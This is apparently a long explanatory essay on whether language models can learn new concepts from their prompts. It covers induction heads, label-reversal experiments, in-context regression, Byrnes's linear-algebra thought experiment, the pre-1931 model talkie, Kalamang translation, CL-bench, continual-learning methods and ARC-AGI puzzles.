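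Induction heads appear suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers as they trained and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. For models with more than one layer, this advantage, measured in log loss, jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Durs" with "leys". They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

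Oddly, the 0.4 reduction was about the same for small and large models, while GPT-3's gains from examples grew with size. The two measures may differ. Larger models also already have a lower penalty at the 50th token, and it is probably harder to reduce a lower penalty by the same amount.

In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, though only on artificial token sequences. Switching off the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Larger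 models may have additional mechanisms for in-context learning, the alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling.

Induction heads can also match words that are similar rather than identical. In a model with 13 billion weights, one induction head helped with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. This is few-shot classification that nobody programmed in. But it relies on the network already representing June and March as similar, so it can't supply a category that was missing from training.

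### What the labels contribute

To test whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used 16 examples per prompt and 26 datasets of this general kind, and scores typically fell by only 0 to 5 points. Even examples whose labels were all wrong were better than no examples. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. The models also relied on the format and often on the set of possible labels. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their models weren't learning new tasks at test time. On a looser definition that includes adapting to the format and the kind of text, they were.

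This is good evidence that the models often fell back on what they already knew, but weaker evidence that they couldn't do anything else. There is no rule to learn from random labels, and a sensible person who saw 16 reviews labelled at random might well ignore the labels and judge the next review as usual. The averages also hide variation, as correct labels raised one model's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases.

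Consistently reversed labels are a better test because a model can learn the reversal from the examples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the positive and negative labels on every example review, did the same in other tasks with two labels, and scored the models against the true answers. A model that follows the examples should score below 50%. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's successors to the original GPT-3, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, and the accuracy of small models generally hardly changed.

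Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM model was near chance with 8 or 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that language models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again finds that larger models are more easily swayed by the labels, and treats this as sensitivity to noise, though it helps when the labels are right.

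So Min and colleagues' strict conclusion doesn't hold for the larger models. But these tests require a model to learn very little. To sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar", it must already be able to tell praise from complaint, and the examples supply only one bit of information, which of the two is "foo". Examples with reversed labels also supply one bit. Another experiment by Wei and colleagues required more learning. Large enough models could sort lists of numbers into two classes separated by a linear boundary, even though the labels didn't indicate what the classes were.

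Instruction tuning, which further trains a pre-trained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, also affects few-shot learning. It made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but it also made the models rely more on the normal meanings of words. When every label in the examples was reversed, untuned PaLM's accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31%, because it often followed the examples, while the tuned models did not fall below chance. A chatbot that ignores unusual examples may therefore do so because of its tuning rather than its architecture.

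### Transformers that know only linear functions

A common objection is that transformers only interpolate, meaning that they succeed on tasks that lie among those they trained on and fail elsewhere. This is nearly impossible to test with internet text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues made the question precise in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training small transformers from scratch on functions the researchers had generated themselves.

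In the main experiment, each prompt has a new hidden list of 20 numbers, w. Each example pairs an input x, also a list of 20 numbers, with an output y, the dot product of w and x. The transformer sees some examples and then has to predict y for a new x. Twenty examples are enough to determine w exactly by least squares, the textbook method of choosing the w that minimises the squared errors.

The transformer had 9.5 million weights and was trained without any text. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million versions of w. If it had stored all of them and used whichever best fit the examples, the error would still have been around 0.2. So the transformer must be computing something close to w from the examples. This rules out the simplest version of the interpolation hypothesis, in which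 the model retrieves the nearest match from its training data.

It doesn't refute the better versions. The test functions were new, but they came from the same random process as the training functions, so they weren't out of distribution. Garg and colleagues therefore also changed the process. The transformer still performed fairly well when they added noise to the outputs. After 40 examples, its error was 0.028 when they tripled the hidden weights, which isn't bad, but 0.58 when they tripled the inputs. Least squares works well under both kinds of rescaling, so the transformer had learned something less general than least squares.

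### How attention can perform a step of gradient descent

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how a network could learn this way even with its own weights frozen. It gives a construction in which an attention layer without the softmax applies gradient descent to a model that exists only in the activations.

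Take the simplest case, y = wx, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query x = 3. The right answer is 6, because w is 2. Let the error be half the sum of the squared mistakes:

$$E(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\big], \qquad \frac{dE}{dw} = 5w - 10$$

The value of w starts at 0, where the slope is −10. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 1 and the prediction for the query to 3. The slope is now −5, so the second step moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each step halves the remaining distance, so the predictions approach 6.

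Attention can do the same calculation. The keys are the inputs, 1 and 2, the values are the outputs, 2 and 4, and the query is 3. Without the softmax, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The layer multiplies each value by its score and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by the step size of 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. The same layer also updates the example positions by subtracting the current predictions, 1 and 2, from the outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer uses these errors as its values and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5.

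In the argument with hogwash9, Byrnes asked why a change in some input-dependent multiplier should count as learning. In this construction, the number that effectively multiplies the query goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, just as it would if a training algorithm were adjusting it. It would be odd to call only one of these changes learning. Byrnes's worry about depth still applies, though, because each step uses a layer.

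The transformer's ordinary training sets the step size and can tune it to typical prompts. In the example, a step size of 0.2 gives the right answer in a single step. A fixed step size may explain the odd results Garg and colleagues got when they rescaled the weights and the inputs. Doubling the hidden weight makes the examples (1, 4) and (2, 8), and a step size of 0.2 moves w from 0 to 4, which is correct. Doubling the inputs instead makes the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), and the same step size moves w to 8, four times the correct value. A learner with a fixed step size should therefore handle weights of an unfamiliar scale but make errors when the inputs have an unfamiliar scale, which is roughly what Garg and colleagues found.

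That's only an analogy, since their transformer had twelve layers with softmax and may well do something else. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) is also about a single layer of attention without softmax, and some researchers think real transformers imitate faster methods than gradient descent. The construction shows that the architecture can learn in this sense, but it is little evidence about what GPT-3 does with film reviews.

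### How varied the training has to be

Whether a transformer acquires a general method depends heavily on its training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up with eight-number tasks and some noise, but limited how many different hidden lists w the training contained. With up to about 64 lists, the transformer behaves as if it had memorised them all and averaged them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This is the best possible approach for tasks that use the training lists, but a poor one for new tasks.

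As the number of tasks grows, the transformer moves towards ridge regression, a version of least squares that discourages large weights and is optimal across all tasks of this kind. The effect of further training changes sharply between 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) and 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) tasks. With 2¹⁴ tasks or fewer, more data on the same tasks moves the transformer back towards the catalogue, while with 2¹⁵ or more it moves the transformer further towards ridge regression.

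For any finite number of tasks, the network could lower its training loss further by storing them all than by learning a general method. Surprisingly, past the threshold it learns the general method anyway, so something about transformers, or about how people train them, favours that method. This inductive bias is helpful, which counts against the idea that the transformer's biases are simply a handicap. However, larger networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold, presumably because they have more room to store tasks. Making a model bigger without making its data more varied could therefore make it less general.

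Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same bell curve as the training tasks, though they call the test tasks "fundamentally new". In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task in their experiments is a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed pole, as if on a globe with everything south of some latitude missing, and then tested it on directions everywhere. When the training angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the training region and badly outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did roughly equally well everywhere, even on directions almost opposite the pole. With noisy examples, this change happened at about 135°.

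This is out-of-distribution generalisation, and an ideal reasoner who assumed every task came from the training distribution would have failed at it. But the transformers had to be trained on most of the space before they generalised to the rest. In ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a pole make up about 94% of all directions, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. Given only a few examples of a task from their own region, the specialised transformers beat least squares because they had a good idea of what to expect, whereas a learner prepared for any task needs more examples.

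All these tasks are still linear functions, and generalizing to another family of functions is harder. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer on functions computed by small random neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions, reaching an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. However, a small neural network can represent a linear function exactly, so linear functions were extremely rare members of the training family rather than outside it. The title of *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) suggests a more limited ability, model selection, which means identifying the family that the examples come from. A transformer that could only select among families it was trained on might handle straight lines and sine waves after training on both, but still fail on a straight line plus a sine wave.

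Transformers have also generalized only slightly beyond their training on a task outside in-context learning. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained to search networks of connected points by looking up to 12 steps ahead. They became nearly perfect within that range and could also manage 13 and 14 steps, but no more. So transformers can do more than interpolate. But when researchers can measure how far they generalize, they usually don't get far beyond their training, and the distance depends on how varied that training was.

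### People under the same conditions

People may also depend on varied data, as transformers do. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared how people and transformers learned to associate images with labels. A review, *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), describes what appears to be the same work. Both relied mainly on the context when the data were diverse and switched to memory when the data were repetitive. People coped better with change because they kept their old strategy while learning a new one, and quickly returned to it when the data changed back. The tasks were simple, so the results may not carry over to more complex learning, such as learning a language.

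*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compares a transformer's weights to the neocortex, since both learn gradually from a lot of experience, and its prompt to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations. On that view, few-shot learning is closer to the short-term half of a two-part system than to a substitute for the neocortex, and nothing passes from it into the frozen weights.

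### How far this supports the meta-learning claim

hogwash9 claimed that pre-training amounts to implicit meta-learning. Transformers clearly can meta-learn, and the small ones do it without anyone programming a learning algorithm into them. What doesn't follow is step (b) of the argument, that a network which gets better at its training task also approaches optimal performance on unseen tasks. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues this was true above the diversity threshold and false below it, where more training favoured the catalogue. Step (d), in which the network recognises a similar known task, describes the catalogue better than it describes the general method. So the argument runs together two ways of doing few-shot learning, and only one of them extends to tasks that are really new.

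Which of the two a large language model uses probably varies by skill. Internet text contains an enormous range of tasks, but nobody knows how to count them or measure how different they are. If GPT-3's training was varied enough for some kinds of rule but not others, that would explain why it succeeded with stray symbols and failed with reversed words. If so, better few-shot learning depends at least as much on more varied training as on model size.

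The small experiments also make the task easier for the transformer by keeping the form of the rule fixed. A transformer trained only on linear functions has to find 8, 10 or 20 numbers, but it never has to discover that the function is linear. Byrnes's doubts were about acquiring concepts whose form is new, which these experiments don't test.

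## Concepts absent from the training data

In March 2026 Byrnes described an experiment that would test his doubts directly. Researchers would train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it. They would then put a linear algebra textbook, or a shelf of them, in the prompt and ask tricky questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail and that it couldn't take the subject any further. He says nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive, because the filter would also have to remove large parts of physics, statistics and computer science.

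Linear algebra is about vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. The vector (1, 0) isn't one, because the matrix turns it into (2, 1), which points in a different direction. To understand eigenvectors, you need to know what a matrix is and then how it multiplies a vector. Linear algebra contains dozens of concepts that depend on each other in this way.

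### Why Byrnes expects failure

Most sentences in a textbook connect one of these concepts to another, so a newcomer who opens it in the middle understands nothing. Byrnes thinks a model with frozen weights is always in this position. It has one forward pass to make sense of the book and produce a useful first token. He argues that the model understands the book no better on later passes, however much it writes, because each pass adds only one token to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

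The number of layers matters because some concepts build on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 12 layers to work out what a matrix is from the definition, 12 more for matrix multiplication and 12 more for eigenvectors. A 30-layer model would run out of layers before it had worked out eigenvectors. Different positions in the text can work on different concepts in parallel, but a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. A model that learned linear algebra in training has the concepts in its weights and can skip most of the chain.

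A student with the same books would take weeks or months to learn the material, and her brain would change as she studied. By the fourth week, she would understand a page that meant nothing to her in the first, and her notes would make sense too. Byrnes considers the notes incidental, because if she could send them back to herself at the start, they would only be another textbook, and she would still need weeks of study.

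He also offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very innovative work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts, and models also tend to fail on idiosyncratic private codebases. This evidence fits his theory, but it also fits almost any theory in which models are better at things they were trained on more.

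### Whether a model can teach itself in writing

A commenter on the post agreed that current models would fail, but thought further scaling might change this. Later passes reread the keys and values stored from earlier positions, and the commenter suggested that, for the next token, changing these isn't very different from changing the weights. Byrnes replied that layer 4 can't read what layer 7 worked out, even at an earlier position. Only the upper layers can therefore use the advanced concepts in the store, and the lower layers have to start from scratch each time.

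The commenter accepted this but argued that the model's written tokens could carry ideas forward. If the upper layers work out that a matrix is a way of transforming space, the model can write this down with an explanation, and on later passes the early layers can use the explanation instead of working the idea out again. Theorems on chain of thought support the general point that written steps get around the limit on depth. Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain that sentence already. He argued that anything the model writes is only more textbook material, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never been trained on linear algebra.

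The commenter thought such a text might well exist for some near-future model. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several of them, and notice when one hasn't worked. This would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Still, the commenter came away a bit less confident.

Byrnes's claim looks too strong for a single concept. "An arrow that the transformation stretches without turning" explains eigenvectors fairly well to anyone who knows about arrows, stretching and turning, and the filtered model would know about all three. The claim is more plausible when concepts build on one another over many levels. Suppose each concept's definition uses two concepts from the level below. Spelling out a first-level concept then takes 2 familiar terms, a second-level one takes 4, and a tenth-level one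 takes 1,024. A model can avoid this by using the concepts' short names, but then it needs enough layers to work through ten levels of definitions. People avoid both problems by getting used to each concept before starting on the next. The claim therefore depends largely on how many levels a model can handle with a given number of layers and a given amount of writing, which neither side estimated.

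It's also unclear what would count as success. Byrnes grants that a model can do anything through its context in a trivial sense, since it could carry out a computer's instructions one by one without understanding the program, but he doesn't count this. Yet a model that answered the tricky questions by following written procedures would pass the test as he stated it, and the remaining objection would be about inefficiency.

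### A language model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes what is probably the nearest thing to the experiment so far. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Digital computers didn't exist then, so writing a computer program should be a new kind of task for talkie. They tested talkie and smaller models of the same kind on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems, and included a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. For comparison, they also tested models with the same architecture trained on web text.

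The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern twins, whose training data included plenty of code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily as training computation increased. However, every correct solution was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the example Levine and colleagues show, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. talkie copied the function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

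Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but letter-shifting ciphers are far older than 1930, so talkie could have learned from its training data that decoding means shifting back. It then had to work out from the prompt which symbol did the shifting. The scoring was also generous. Under this rule, a model that gets a problem right on 1% of attempts would solve it 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

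Some later text also got past the filter. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-weight version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A little code might have got through too, which would make the few successes less impressive.

Part of talkie's gap in Python probably comes from the poor quality of its training text, which was all scanned from printed pages and is often full of errors. In controlled tests, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. talkie also trailed its modern twin on general knowledge, and leaving out questions about things that came after 1930 only halved that gap. The two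 models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy.

talkie is also small. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's. And nobody gave it a Python textbook. The test measured few-shot learning of an unfamiliar notation, whereas Byrnes's question is about learning from explanations. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level successor and thought they could find enough old text for a GPT-3.5-level one. If the successors still only edit the examples, that would support Byrnes. If they start to write programs of several steps, it would count against him, especially if a manual in the prompt makes a difference.

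The concept of an SVG, a type of image file written as code, is missing from talkie's training data. Willison (2026) asked the chat version for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, without giving any examples. It replied that one "was generated in 1860" and described the pelican's posture. Willison also notes that the chat version is less pure than the base model because modern Claude models helped to train it.

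### Translating from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether language models could learn a language from the prompt. The material was several hundred pages of a field linguist's reference work, including a grammar, a word list and a small collection of sentences with English translations. For comparison, a person learned Kalamang from the same material.

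Translation quality was measured with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction, while the human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. The gap was larger when translating into Kalamang, which requires producing the unfamiliar forms. Still, the models' scores were surprisingly close to the human's for a language that was nearly or entirely absent from their training data.

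This would be awkward for Byrnes if the improvement came from the book's grammatical explanations, which refer to each other. But the book also contains many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which models had seen a little of in training. An ordinary translation model that they trained further on the sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

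The success with Kalamang therefore seems to come mostly from few-shot learning and looking up words. Grammatical information did help with more linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may benefit more from a grammar. But even this test is easier than Byrnes's. Kalamang's words are new to a model, but its grammar is explained with concepts, such as possession and word order, that linguists have applied to thousands of languages. Since the models barely benefited from explanations that used familiar concepts, they are unlikely to do better when the concepts are new too.

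### Rules and facts written to be new

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a broader test called CL-bench, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of material that models shouldn't already know. Specialists invented some of it, such as a legal system for a fictional country or a programming language. They created some by altering real facts or definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The prompt contains everything a model needs. When Dou and colleagues left the material out, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so remembered facts can't explain much of any score.

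Ten leading models of the time, all of which reasoned before answering, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%.

These low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, which they aren't, a model that met each one 90% of the time would pass about 17% of tasks (0.9¹⁶·⁶), almost exactly the average score. Between a third and almost half of each model's failed answers included a formatting error. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to use an undocumented function to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused, but its alternative left out a compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. Its answer met two of the task's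 four criteria. These omissions look more like oversights than a failure to grasp a new concept.

GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that apply made-up laws and regulations, which mainly require finding the right provision and applying it. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems, which are the closest to the linear algebra in Byrnes's experiment. Models also scored about 6 points lower when they had to discover a law from data than when the material stated the rules. These results would make sense if models can look things up in new material but struggle to build on it. But the low mathematics scores might also reflect the difficulty of proofs, which are hard even in familiar mathematics. Separating these explanations would require pairing each invented system with a familiar one of the same difficulty.

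Stronger models ignored the material somewhat less often, but all the models misused it about equally often, in 60 to 66% of their failures. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The same change barely helped GPT-5.2 on several kinds of task and made it worse on some. If Byrnes is right, extra reasoning should help little when the concepts are new, so these results mildly support him, although a model on the low setting still does some reasoning.

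Several generations of models have come out since these tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks CL-bench using results from the public leaderboard. In June 2026, the site LLM Stats listed a single result, 20.5% for MiniMax M3, which would have ranked third when the benchmark launched. This score is weak evidence about what the strongest models of 2026 can do, because M3 isn't one of them and its developer reported the score itself.

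### What Byrnes means by real continual learning

Even a model that mastered the textbook in its prompt would lose that knowledge when the conversation ended. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories.

Byrnes expects a learner to do more than remember. His central examples are AlphaZero, which improved over a million games against itself, and a person 20 years into a new career. Such learners gain new ways of understanding things as well as new facts, and they can build on what they have learned. They can also start from almost nothing and discover strategies that nobody has shown them. Byrnes accepts that a model with frozen weights might match what people learn in a minute, because attention can imitate a few steps of weight updates, but he doesn't think it can match what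 they learn in years.

For some purposes, keeping notes outside the model may be enough. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) paired frozen models with a memory that turns each completed task into short written rules, which the model can look up later. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the memory filled and stayed flat without it. All three researchers work at a firm called The Memory Company. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more generally that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

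Byrnes replies to this kind of proposal by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The database contains a rule about safe laser pulses, but he can't use it because he doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is. This doesn't really contradict *Prosaic Continual Learning*, because most practical purposes don't require a new field of science. The commenter in the serial-depth debate similarly argued that automating much of AI research may require few concepts that a model doesn't already have.

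### Training that continues after release

The obvious way to make knowledge last is to keep training the model, but training on new material can overwrite weights that older skills depend on. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, isn't inevitable. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers trained six models further on text from after each model's cutoff date. The models picked up new knowledge, though the Llama models gained little, and five of the six also got better at questions about earlier events.

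Recalling a fact is easier than using it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which learned twenty facts one after another. With every training method, varied examples of a fact helped the models answer new questions about it more than repeating the same statement did. A single mention in a textbook provides no such variety, so it is a poor way for a model to learn to use a concept, as Byrnes suspected in his 2020 example of quantum capacitance.

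*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, improved the financial answers quickly but lost almost all the gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT, which trains the weights on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, finished no worse than it started on any of the three tasks.

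The same caution was harmful when facts changed. In a second experiment, the model had to learn month-to-month changes in Wikipedia while keeping everything else the same. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the changes best but also lost some of the unchanged facts. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that strengthens the better answers in a batch, did best overall at updating some facts without damaging others. No method handled every kind of change well. Larger models might behave differently, but the results suggest that storing new knowledge and preserving old knowledge are separate problems, and that solving one can make the other worse.

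### Writing a document into the weights

Ordinary training is also slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Sakana AI that is meant to put a document into a model's weights in under a second. It uses a LoRA adapter, which is a small correction to a large grid of weights. For a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers, the correction is the product of a 1,000 × 8 grid and an 8 × 1,000 grid, so it takes only 16,000 numbers to specify. Training normally has to find these numbers separately for each document. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that is trained to read a document and output the adapter directly.

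In training, the hypernetwork sees many documents, each with some questions. A frozen language model answers the questions with the document in its prompt, and a copy with the adapter answers them without the document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here c is the document, x is a question and y is an answer. θ stands for the frozen weights, and H(c) for the changes the hypernetwork makes to them after processing c. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the adapted copy assigns the same probabilities to answers as the original does with the document in its context.

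Charakorn and colleagues first hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window. On a standard reading-comprehension test, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt. Training an adapter for each passage in the ordinary way took over 100 seconds and gave worse results, though Charakorn and colleagues expect it would outperform the hypernetwork given enough time.

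*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. The hypernetwork converts a new document of up to 4,096 tokens into an adapter for the model. Given the correct preceding tokens, the adapted model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. This test measures recitation, and *Internalizer* presents the result as a basis for further training, with tests on real tasks still to come.

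In reply to a commenter, Byrnes called Doc-to-LoRA a cool idea but not real continual learning. Its design supports him. It is trained to reproduce what the model can already do with a document in its prompt, so if the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, even a perfect copy of its answers won't make sense. The hypernetwork also computes each layer's weight changes from the activations entering that layer, so what the upper layers work out doesn't affect the lower layers' weights. In ordinary training, corrections pass from the top of the network to the bottom. Doc-to-LoRA processes the sections of a long document separately, so it can't use anything learned from chapter one when it processes chapter five.

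The last of these limits looks easier to remove. One could generate an adapter from the first chapter, install it, and have the changed model read the second, which is closer to how the student learns. Another commenter asked whether much larger adapters, updated repeatedly this way, might count as real continual learning. They would at least let one lesson build on another, but errors could also accumulate, and the studies of sequential training show that later updates easily damage earlier ones.

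Byrnes accepts that a loop in which models keep training on their own output would be continual learning in his sense, though he has doubts about where it would lead. A lot depends on whether an external check can separate good ideas from bad ones. In the comparison of eight methods, GRPO did well at learning facts with clear right answers. It did worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where a well-reasoned prediction can still turn out wrong. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine who won. Proof-checking software can provide a similar check in mathematics, and a commenter took a recent system of this kind as evidence that such loops could work. Byrnes replied that people were doing mathematics long before they had proof-checking software.

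## The ARC-AGI puzzles, built to resist memorisation

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be new to any system tested on them. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Untrained people find most of the puzzles easy, but for five years language models failed nearly all of them. By September 2026 the best models scored above 90% on the first two versions, and one had scored 99.9% on the third, though only with settings its developer had recommended.

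### Chollet's account of intelligence

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet defines intelligence as the ratio between the range of new situations a system can handle and the information it started from, which includes both experience and inborn knowledge. By this measure, a child who plays decent chess after 20 games is more intelligent than a program that needs 20 million, even if the program wins. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it by adding data. Chollet remarks that with nearly unlimited examples, even a program that looks up the closest stored example could play video games at a superhuman level.

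He thinks language models got their skill this way. In his view, training gives a model millions of small programs for processing text, and a prompt is an address that retrieves one of them or something in between them. For a few months after its release, for example, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question with one kilo of each is common on the web, and the model repeated the usual answer.

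Chollet accepts that such models acquire useful abstractions, though from far more data than people need. He thinks they can't combine these abstractions into a new program on the spot. Byrnes was less strict and allowed that frozen models could go a couple of steps beyond familiar concepts. As a remedy, Chollet wants neural networks to guide program synthesis, not to copy the neocortex. Program synthesis is a search through possible programs for one that reproduces all the examples.

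### One puzzle

This invented puzzle is much smaller than the real ones. Digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1       Example 2       Example 3       Test
030    000      000    000      200    000      601
000 -> 000      400 -> 000      000 -> 200      700 -> ?
000    030      000    400      500    500      000
```

The first example fits several rules: move everything down two rows, turn the grid upside down, or let everything fall to the bottom. The second fits only the last of these, because the 4 has just one row to move and turning the grid upside down would leave it in the middle. The third shows that a falling cell stops when it lands on another. In the test, the 7 falls to the bottom, the 6 lands on top of it, and the 1 falls two rows, which gives 000, 600, 701. No example has two cells falling in the same column, so the solver has to combine the parts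 of the rule.

Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and a puzzle typically comes with two to six examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists typical rules, such as completing a pattern or removing everything except the largest structure. Chollet tried to restrict the puzzles to "core knowledge", the understanding of things like objects and basic geometry that people are thought to be born with, so facts and vocabulary shouldn't help.

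### From still grids to games without instructions

Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning, often with several rules applied in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on a version 2 puzzle.

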